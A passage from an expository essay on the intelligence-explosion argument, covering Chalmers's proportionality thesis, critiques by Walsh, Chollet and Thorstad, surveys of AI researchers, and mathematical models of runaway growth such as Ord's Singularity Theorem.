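3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries.

These time limits make Chalmers far more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision to stop. Chalmers does not count every obstacle as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion trivial. If clever machines turned out to be unable to design cleverer ones, his argument would be wrong, even with the qualification "absent defeaters".

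Chalmers gives two reasons to expect machines of human-level intelligence. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will learn to simulate it closely, and a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a flaw in the argument from evolution. Observers exist only where evolution has produced intelligence, so its success on Earth doesn't show that the task is easy. Chalmers took this objection seriously enough to rest his case mainly on simulation. No AI company has taken that approach, so the debate about human-level AI is now mostly about neural networks trained on text.

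Whether people can get from human-level AI to AI+ depends on how they build the first human-level machines. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a more exact simulation wouldn't necessarily be more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible. This part of the argument has held up best, as companies have made each generation of language models more capable by enlarging and refining much the same method.

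Models trained on human writing may stall near the level of the people who wrote it, but in the board game Go, at least, machines did not stop at human level. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, and within days it played better than the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that Go programs improved this fast without anything like a machine redesigning itself. However, the rules of Go determine exactly who has won, and few subjects have such a reliable test of success.

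### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers repairs Good's argument at the step from AI+ to AI++. He assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. According to the thesis, it can design machines 10 per cent more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people were able to design this machine, it can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The successor can then do the same, and so on.

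Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent increase might lead to an increase of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table shows both cases from a starting level of 100.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5% ...) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
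| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

If gains stay constant, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designers, but if gains halve with each generation, no generation passes 121.4. The first generation is the same in both columns, so an observer who had seen only one machine outdo its designers could not tell which process was under way.

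Shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling. If each generation's gain is 10 per cent divided by the generation's number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on), intelligence rises without limit. But a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> generations, so in practice the effect is the same as a ceiling.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of convergence in one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. Chalmers replied in a 2012 paper, also called *The Singularity*, that his definitions exclude it, since a machine counts as the next in the series only if it beats its predecessor by a fixed minimum. That is formally correct but doesn't help much, because if the gains shrink below the minimum, there is no next machine, and the claim that there always will be one is false. Chalmers plainly knew that his argument depended on this, because he wrote that he was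 mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

In the first column of the table, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations; it can fail after that without affecting the conclusion. It doesn't determine how long a generation takes, so Chalmers separately assumes that machine designers will run on much faster hardware than brains. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work *as the designers experience it*, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in hyperbolic growth, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. He grants that physics would stop this well short of infinity.

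He also falls back on faster machines if the gains in intelligence do shrink. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in years, and thinks it would be nearly as far beyond people as AI++, even if it were no cleverer.

### One scale or many skills?

A 10 per cent gain in intelligence means something only if intelligence is a quantity. Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, and other critics doubt that it is the kind of quantity that can support this argument. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises Walsh's point that growth that looks exponential on one scale can look like a straight line on another. Chalmers had already conceded that for any measure on which his argument works, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. Changing the scale doesn't change what the machines can do, so the concession is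 less damaging than it looks. But it means that nobody can confirm the thesis by choosing a convenient measure.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made a deeper objection in a 2017 essay, whose summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that at present "our environment, not our brain" limits human intelligence. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. Kevin Kelly argued similarly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He thinks minds differ along many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Squirrels, for example, remember where they buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do, but nobody expects them to overtake humans.

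In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky addresses the complaint that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world. He answers that this is "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". The comparison shows that a difference between minds can matter enormously. It is weaker evidence that brains alone make the difference, since a person raised without language, tools or other people would not seem very powerful to a chimpanzee.

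Chalmers had responded to a version of this objection in 2012. Three of his critics thought that AI would leave out understanding, a body or a culture. He replied that designers could supply whatever turned out to be essential, for example by giving a machine a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. This answers the claim that machines can't become intelligent, but not the claim that their surroundings limit how fast they improve, because a machine with a body still has to wait for physical processes.

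Chalmers's better reply drops the word "intelligence". The argument needs only one ability, G, that lets a system make others with more of G, and another ability, H, that people care about and that rises with G. G might be skill at programming and H might be skill at science. If G explodes, so does H. Kelly could then be right that minds have many dimensions, and the argument would still hold, because it needs only one suitable dimension. But this raises a new question about how closely the abilities are linked. Machines might become superb at programming machines that program, while barely improving at diplomacy or biology. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and admits that the question is open. He notes that the link between G and H may be less direct, since a good designer of systems might not be good at biology but might be able to build a system that is.

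### Does a better mind make a better designer?

Even with a clear measure of intelligence, a more intelligent system might not be better at designing intelligent systems. Walsh thinks people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. A program that learns Go from its own games gets better at Go without getting better at learning.

Like Vinge, Walsh uses the example of a fast-thinking dog, which in his version would never win at chess. In response, *AGI Safety Literature Review* cites Bostrom's estimate that a machine might think a million times faster than a person, and Kaj Sotala's argument that machines could also develop better mental representations. Only Sotala's argument addresses the example, since the dog already thinks fast. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) examines Walsh's six arguments one by one. His disagreement is mild, since he had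 published similar arguments a year before Walsh. He allows that the singularity may not happen and only leans towards thinking that it will.

At one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley, a teacher offered a parody of Good's argument. Suppose a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, but nobody believes its conclusion. Chalmers replies that it isn't clear that anyone could train the first superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that human brains can absorb only so much. He thinks AI design may differ in these respects. It probably does differ in the last, since a designer can give a machine more memory and processors, but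 the parody shows that the case for an explosion has to rest on facts about AI design, not on the form of Good's argument.

People are intelligent designers, but they have not redesigned themselves. Chollet noted that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. This is correct but proves little, because by the same reasoning, people in 1900 could have concluded that human brains could not build an aeroplane. People also lack most of what they would need to redesign themselves. They can't copy a brain, change part of it, test the result the same afternoon and restore the original if it fails, as programmers routinely do with software.

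In his commentary, Hanson mentioned the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, and suggested that this and cultural growth would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points, enough for AI+ at best. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity, which has changed little, from techne, a broader ability to solve problems with the help of artefacts, which has grown enormously. A proponent can reply that this shows ability can grow greatly without any change in brains. The growth of techne also supports Chollet, because it came from many people adding to shared tools and knowledge over a long time, and a single clever mind might not speed that up much.

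Walsh is suspicious of the idea that the intelligence explosion would begin at human level, as though that level were special. It might be special because people design AI now, so a machine that matched them at that job would add to the supply of designers. Chalmers points out that the process could in principle begin below human level, with a system that was poor at most things but good at improving itself.

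### Thorstad and the burden of proof

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the most thorough attack on the argument. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to grant that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. The hypothesis requires machines to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, at an accelerating rate. He argues that such an extraordinary claim starts with a low probability, so its supporters need a great deal of strong evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations or proof that such growth is possible.

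He has four further reasons for doubt. Three belong to the discussion of diminishing returns: ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and physical limits rule out one way of improving after another. The fourth is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

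Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about who has the burden of proof. Chalmers thinks proponents must argue that there are no serious obstacles, and opponents must say which obstacle they expect. Thorstad puts the burden on proponents alone. He seems right about the strong version of the claim, in which machines pull far ahead within months or a few years. Chalmers defends a weaker version, that superintelligence will come within centuries if nothing prevents it, and it is less obvious that this should start with a low probability. In 2012 Chalmers wrote that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which is compatible with most of what Thorstad says.

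Thorstad's criticism of the positive arguments is harder to answer. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is the example of Alan Turing. Chalmers says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the very beginning, before the easy discoveries were used up, can't show that large gains will continue over many generations. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. If the thesis is only about design ability, the example still fails, because Turing's computers could not design anything.

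Bostrom argues differently, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimization power, by the system's resistance to improvement, its recalcitrance, and the result is the rate at which intelligence rises. An explosion follows if effort is high while resistance stays low. Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance into three groups:

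- Some are plausible but modest. People could speed up a simulated brain, give a machine more to read or run it on better hardware, and none of this obviously leads to superintelligence.
- Others restate the hope. Bostrom suggests that a single clever insight into software might be enough, or that a machine might turn its general reasoning on itself once that reasoning was good enough, and gives no evidence that either is likely.
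- The last misreads history. To get growth that accelerates without limit, Bostrom supposes that computers have doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. In fact chip companies had to increase their research effort eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep Moore's law going.

The third criticism weakens the argument most, because Bostrom's fastest scenario depends on machines becoming easier to improve as they get better, and the record he uses suggests the opposite.

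### What AI practice has answered

Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially, and one has appeared since 2024. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the programming or research tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it reported that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. That is roughly seventeenfold a year, much faster than the growth in computing power used for training. A model that can do a ten-hour task isn't necessarily ten times as intelligent as one that can do a one-hour task, so the measure answers Thorstad's challenge but doesn't quite establish the growth in intelligence that Chalmers's argument needs.

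Thorstad's remark about Turing's computers is also a somewhat weaker objection to the general idea now that AI systems can write and test software for other AI systems. He was too quick to dismiss Bostrom's suggestion about giving machines more to read. He doubted that a machine would suddenly become superintelligent by absorbing the whole Library of Congress, and none has, but training on that much text gave models far broader abilities than most sceptics expected.

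His central point still stands. Nobody has shown that a model 10 per cent better at AI research produces a successor 10 per cent better again, let alone 49 times in a row. People have also been spending more money, buying more chips and hiring more researchers, so even a steep curve doesn't show how much of the rise comes from the machines.

He also asked for a notion of intelligence that would make sense of a thousandfold increase. He suggested one possible measure, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet published in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. Models can now solve nearly all the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 per cent. But a test with a top mark of 100 can't measure intelligence a thousand times greater than ours.

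Experiments in which models improve themselves also support Thorstad. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews a range of them and finds that the gains in most soon level off. A model that criticises and rewrites its own answers stops improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own coding software, relies on benchmarks that people designed. As the contrast with Go also showed, machines improve themselves well where something outside them reliably marks their work.

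Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement may have a threshold, an idea they take from von Neumann. In the late 1940s he asked how a machine could build something as complex as itself, since factories usually make things simpler than factories. He concluded that machines below a certain size can produce only simpler machines, but that above it the process "can become explosive". Zhang and colleagues think the comparable minimum for self-improvement may be the ability to form an accurate description of oneself and act on it, and that present models fall short. This is an analogy, and they have no scale for measuring the shortfall. The experiments they review are also a poor guide to what AI companies do, because the companies still use human researchers and outside tests. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against machines that improve themselves unaided than against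 faster AI research in general.

### What AI researchers think

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues put a version of the argument to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They asked how likely it was that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

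| Is the argument broadly correct? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29 per cent thought it was probably right. The results changed surprisingly little in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, given how much AI changed in those seven years, with slightly more than half giving the argument at least an even chance of being right. Researchers seem to doubt that machines will far surpass people quickly more than they doubt that it will happen at all. In 2016 the median answer gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, but a 50 per cent chance within thirty years. By 2022 the thirty-year figure was 60 per cent. Chalmers's "within decades"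 is close to what the typical respondent expected. The surveys don't show why people answered as they did, and many had probably not thought about the question before the survey.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of AI systems recursively improving themselves, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews, most often a shortage of computing power. Fifteen researchers distinguished running experiments from coming up with good ideas for them, and usually expected the ideas to be harder for machines. Two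 thought the real difficulty was judging which ideas were good.

The main division was between companies and universities. Most of the researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path from coding assistants to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. One former company researcher explained the difference by saying that people inside had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and company researchers admitted that believers tend to leave universities for industry. One doctoral student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

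The numbers can't represent the whole field. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 through papers on closely related subjects and ten through recommendations and their own contacts, so the sample leans towards people who already took the idea seriously. One author worked out the categories for the interviews, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. A researcher at a leading company complicated the division, because he or she thought that self-improvement was gradual and had already begun, and that people were wrong to picture it as something that somebody will switch on one day.

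## When feedback leads to runaway growth: the mathematics

A feedback loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems doesn't have to run away. It may speed up without limit, settle into steady growth or fade, depending on how strongly the pace of improvement responds to the capability the systems already have. Many models of the loop start from one short equation:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

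Here A is the capability of the best AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The growth exponent r measures the strength of the feedback. Doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and raises it by only 41 per cent if r is ½.

### Solving the equation

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so that capability at first grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year whatever the value of r. If r is 1, the solution is A = e<sup>0.1t</sup>, where t is the time in years. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of 6.9 years. For every other value of r, the solution is

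A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]<sup>1/(1 − r)</sup>

With r = ½ this becomes (1 + 0.05t)², which keeps rising but falls further behind the exponential. With r = 2 it becomes 1/(1 − 0.1t), which goes to infinity at year 10. For any r above 1, the solution goes to infinity at year 1/((r − 1)k), which is year 20 for r = 1.5 and year 100 for r = 1.1.

The doubling times show why r = 1 is the dividing line. Each doubling takes 2<sup>1 − r</sup> times as long as the one before. When r is ½, this factor is 1.41, so the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the next 11.7. When r is 2, the factor is ½, and the doublings take 5 years, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, for a total of 10 years. For any r above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes that he was surprised that setting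 the exponent to 2 produced an infinity. He then found that an exponent barely above 1 also produces one, but later.

Some economists have rejected such equations because of the infinity. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a paper that accepts a model of knowledge only if knowledge neither becomes infinite nor starts from zero at a finite date. This rules out any r above 1, which makes knowledge infinite at some future date, and any r below 1, which makes it zero at some past date (twenty years before the start in the example with r = ½). Only exponential growth, where r = 1, meets both conditions. Sandberg replies that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists use it wherever it works. Sandberg found nine meanings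 of "technological singularity" in the literature, one of them infinite progress, and noted that few people, if any, think infinite progress plausible, naming Tipler as a possible exception.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

A power of A is only one way to describe the feedback. In general, the rate of improvement could depend on capability through any function f, so that dA/dt = f(A). Whether such a curve reaches infinity depends on the total time it needs for the climb. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from a starting level A<sub>0</sub> takes

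t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A<sub>0</sub> to infinity

The curve reaches infinity at t* if this integral converges, meaning that it has a finite value, but never gets there in finite time if the integral diverges. The function f must also stay above zero as the curve rises, or growth will stop where f reaches zero. In the example with r = 2, the integral comes to ten years, as before.

If dA/dt = A log A, using natural logarithms, the growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so A grows faster than any exponential. But A is still finite on every date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but without limit. The solution is a double exponential, A<sub>0</sub> raised to the power e<sup>t</sup>.

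Because log 1 is zero, this equation gives no growth from a starting level of 1. Moravec instead used A(1 + log A), which otherwise behaves the same way. The table compares it with the earlier examples. All four curves start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year.

| Year | r = ½ | r = 1 (exponential) | A(1 + log A) (double exponential) | r = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
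| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | 595 | – |
| 30 | 6.25 | 20.1 | about 190 million | – |

Only a small change in the formula separates the last two columns. When Moravec squared the logarithmic factor, to get A(1 + log A)², the infinity came back. When he instead kept the original factor and multiplied by its logarithm, he got a triple exponential and no infinity. One can keep adding logarithms of logarithms in this way, but at each stage, raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes the curve blow up.

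Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires r to be exactly 1. A log A looks even more like a coincidence, but Ord thinks it could arise quite naturally. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they benefit from the others' discoveries. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A.

Kurzweil had given the same argument in 2003, in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He thought the internet's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value is n log n. Although people associate him more than anyone with the word "singularity", he thought a true mathematical singularity was unlikely. Ord quotes his reason, that it is "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

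Kurzweil did imagine a way round this in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, where he suggests that intelligence could exceed any finite level if a future civilisation learned to create and colonise other universes. He likens this to a singularity in a mathematical function. The comparison is loose, because even an ordinary exponential eventually exceeds any finite level, whereas a function with a singularity exceeds them all by a fixed date.

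His own model of computing also avoids infinity only because its spending on computers grows at a steady rate, whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg points out that if better knowledge also raised spending, for example by making the economy richer, the same equations would reach infinity at a finite date.

### Solomonoff's computer scientists

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, got his "infinity point" from a model of this kind. He imagined a time when people could buy machines as good at computer science as human computer scientists. Let c be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

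dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = ac

The community grows as fast as the money buys new machines, and computing power per dollar improves faster when more researchers are working on it. Solomonoff set the constant a at 0.173, so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. Together the two equations give

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² makes this equation similar to the case r = 2, and c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. If R is 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has, and c reaches infinity after 4.62 years. This takes 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. (These are Solomonoff's figures, each about a tenth of a year too high.) Spending a hundredth as much therefore delays infinity by only about seventeen years.

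He also proposed a timetable. He guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. If prices halved about every four years, this would fall to 100 million dollars in about 2025. If someone then spent ten million dollars a year, the infinity point would follow around 2036. This timetable covers only the hardware. The machines would also need a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to fifty years to develop.

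Solomonoff did not expect growth to become infinite, because such results in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. In his model, computing power per dollar doubles every 4/c years, so by the time the community is a hundred times its original size, the doubling time is two weeks and the infinity is about six weeks away. Chip factories, however, take years to build. His hundredfold prediction therefore depends on the last part of the curve, where the equations are least likely to be valid.

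In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that he might have been too cautious about the machines. Human scientists can share only what they can put into words, but the parts of one large machine could share everything, so he thought a machine n times as large might do much more than n times as much science.

### Two years, one year, six months

Ord reduces Solomonoff's model to a simpler case that Chalmers also used. In this case, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so their speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six more months, and so on, becoming infinite after four years.

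Yudkowsky had posted this version to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, writing that "computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". Hanson (1996) replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the doubling. Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he had meant the example only to illustrate positive feedback. He no longer defended it as a plausible scenario, because nothing justified assuming that the doubling would continue for ever or that machines would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. But he thought it left out some reasons to expect faster progress, chiefly that machines might become more intelligent as well as quicker.

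In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) looked for the least improvement that would still produce an infinity. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, because the gains from a better sorting method, a better processor layout and a smaller circuit multiply together. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's law. If computers also add knowledge, in proportion to their speed, progress looks like Moore's law for a long time, then bends upwards and reaches infinity.

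He soon decided that this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he let computing power rise only in proportion to knowledge, the curve became an ordinary exponential. When he made it proportional to the square of knowledge, the curve again reached infinity in a finite time. A square isn't far-fetched, because the power of each computer and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge. Sandberg describes a similar effect in economic models, where past discoveries and growing capital can together produce explosive growth that neither would produce alone.

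The same threshold appears in the example with the researchers. The total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double each round. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds of research take two years, six months, under three months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, and the total grows without limit. A hundred rounds then take about ten years, and a million take about twenty-nine.

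### Ord's theorem

Except for the four-year example, these models treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. In his August 2026 paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord objects that real improvement comes in rounds. An AI system may help design a chip, make the training of the next model more efficient or rewrite the software around itself, but the gain can't help with further research until that work is done. He compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are thirty metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps.

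The steps keep capability finite after any finite number of rounds, because a finite number of finite additions can't give an infinite total, whatever function determines their size. For example, suppose that each round adds A² to capability A, the counterpart of r = 2. Starting from 1, capability grows roughly double exponentially, to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442.

To bring in the calendar, Ord writes T<sub>n</sub> for the generation time, the time taken by the nth round, and A<sub>n</sub> for capability after n rounds. His Singularity Theorem holds that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions are both true:

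- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + ... have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The name comes from the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances to reach the end of a track.
- **The boundlessness condition.** A<sub>n</sub> eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

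The proof is short. If the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no ceiling, all the rounds finish by a fixed date, and by then capability has passed every finite level. Both conditions are necessary. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds won't lift it above that ceiling.

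The generation time has to fall towards zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have no finite sum, but if the nth time is 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>, the sum is finite. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two examples. If the nth round takes 1/n years and each round multiplies capability, A, by 2<sup>A</sup>, capability grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. If the nth round instead takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/n to A, capability reaches infinity after about 101 years. This second case doesn't look like an explosion at first. If A starts at zero, it takes 64 years and more than 10<sup>43</sup> rounds to reach 100, and then passes every finite level in the following 37 years.

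A shrinking doubling time is therefore a poor guide to whether growth will reach a singularity. In the series 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, with one round a year, capability doubles once in the first year and more than five times in the fourth. The doubling time approaches zero, but there is no singularity because the generation time stays at one year.

One objection is that neat rounds are artificial, because AI companies run many overlapping projects and improve something every day. Ord responds with a continuous model in which today's rate of improvement depends on capability some fixed time ago, to allow for the delay in putting a gain to use. Capability can't reach infinity in this model either. During any period no longer than the delay, the rate of improvement depends only on levels of capability already reached, which are finite. The delay is what prevents infinite capability, and the rounds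 are just a convenient way to represent it.

### A floor of three months

The Zeno condition seems impossible to meet in practice, because every physical process takes some time. In Ord's examples, a loop takes decades for a successor to the machines that print the finest chips, months for a better way to train a model, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. He thinks the loops that take seconds would soon run out of useful changes if everything else stayed the same. This judgement about AI research is not part of the theorem, but it matters more than the theorem for how fast improvement could go. If quick software changes were enough to keep improvement going, the minimum generation time would be seconds rather than months.

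Suppose that no round in the four-year example can take less than 3 months. The rounds then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later round also takes 3 months.

| Years since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 4.75 | – | 256 |
| 5.75 | – | 4,096 |

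The two columns are identical for the first 3.75 years. After that, in the version with a floor, the researchers' speed doubles every three months, compared with two years at the start. It therefore rises 16-fold each year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

This result also assumes that every round doubles speed. If each round added only a fixed amount, the floor would make growth linear. If each round multiplied speed by a larger factor than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential but still wouldn't reach infinity. Ord therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but not singular as the normal case for an intelligence explosion, although the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup> can't produce it.

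### The phases of an explosion

Ord expects that an explosion, if it happened, might pass through four phases. The figures below are invented to show the pattern. Each round improves capability by 10 per cent, and a round takes a year as long as people do all the research.

| Phase | What happens to the rounds | Growth in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | People do the research, and each round takes a year | 10 per cent a year |
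| Transition | AI takes over more of the work, and each round is a tenth shorter than the last | Rises over about nine years, from 10 per cent a year to more than 200 per cent |
| Machine-speed exponential | Rounds can't get shorter than a month | Just over threefold a year |
| Levelling off | Each round brings a smaller gain as capability nears a ceiling | Falls towards zero |

Growth is faster than exponential only during the transition. If the rounds kept getting shorter by a tenth for ever, their number would reach infinity ten years after the transition began, so a hyperbola could describe most of the transition well. It would fail once the rounds stopped getting shorter. In the example, capability at that point is only about ten times what it was when the transition began, and it may still be far below the ceiling.

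Ord acknowledges that almost nobody in the field expected the infinity, so the theorem is useful mainly for identifying a second limit. Earlier discussions mostly concerned how high capability could go. Ord shows that a limit on how short a round can get also ends the runaway part of the growth, and may do so much sooner.

### Too fast for people without being infinite

None of this makes an intelligence explosion safe. A 16-fold rise every year would outpace most institutions long before anyone could check whether the curve was singular. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would be about 300 times as great after a year, yet still finite on every later date. Ord points out that faster progress could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade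 of progress, but safety research and public debate might not speed up to match.

Solomonoff had the same worry in 1985. He listed relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear fission, fusion bombs, lasers and large computers as products of the previous hundred years, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He hoped that intelligent machines could explain each new technology and predict its effects on society, but warned that people might not use those predictions wisely.

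Growth doesn't have to accelerate for the change to seem sudden. Sandberg describes a simple model, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. People are bad at noticing differences among systems much less capable than themselves, so machines might seem stuck at a low level for years, then cross the narrow range of human ability and exceed it.

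### Reading the curve from inside

A finite stretch of data can't settle which kind of growth is under way. In the example that starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent a year, capability reaches infinity in year 100 if r is 1.1, but never does if r is 1. Yet after ten years the two values are 2.87 and 2.72, a difference of less than 6 per cent, and measurements of AI capability are rarely that precise.

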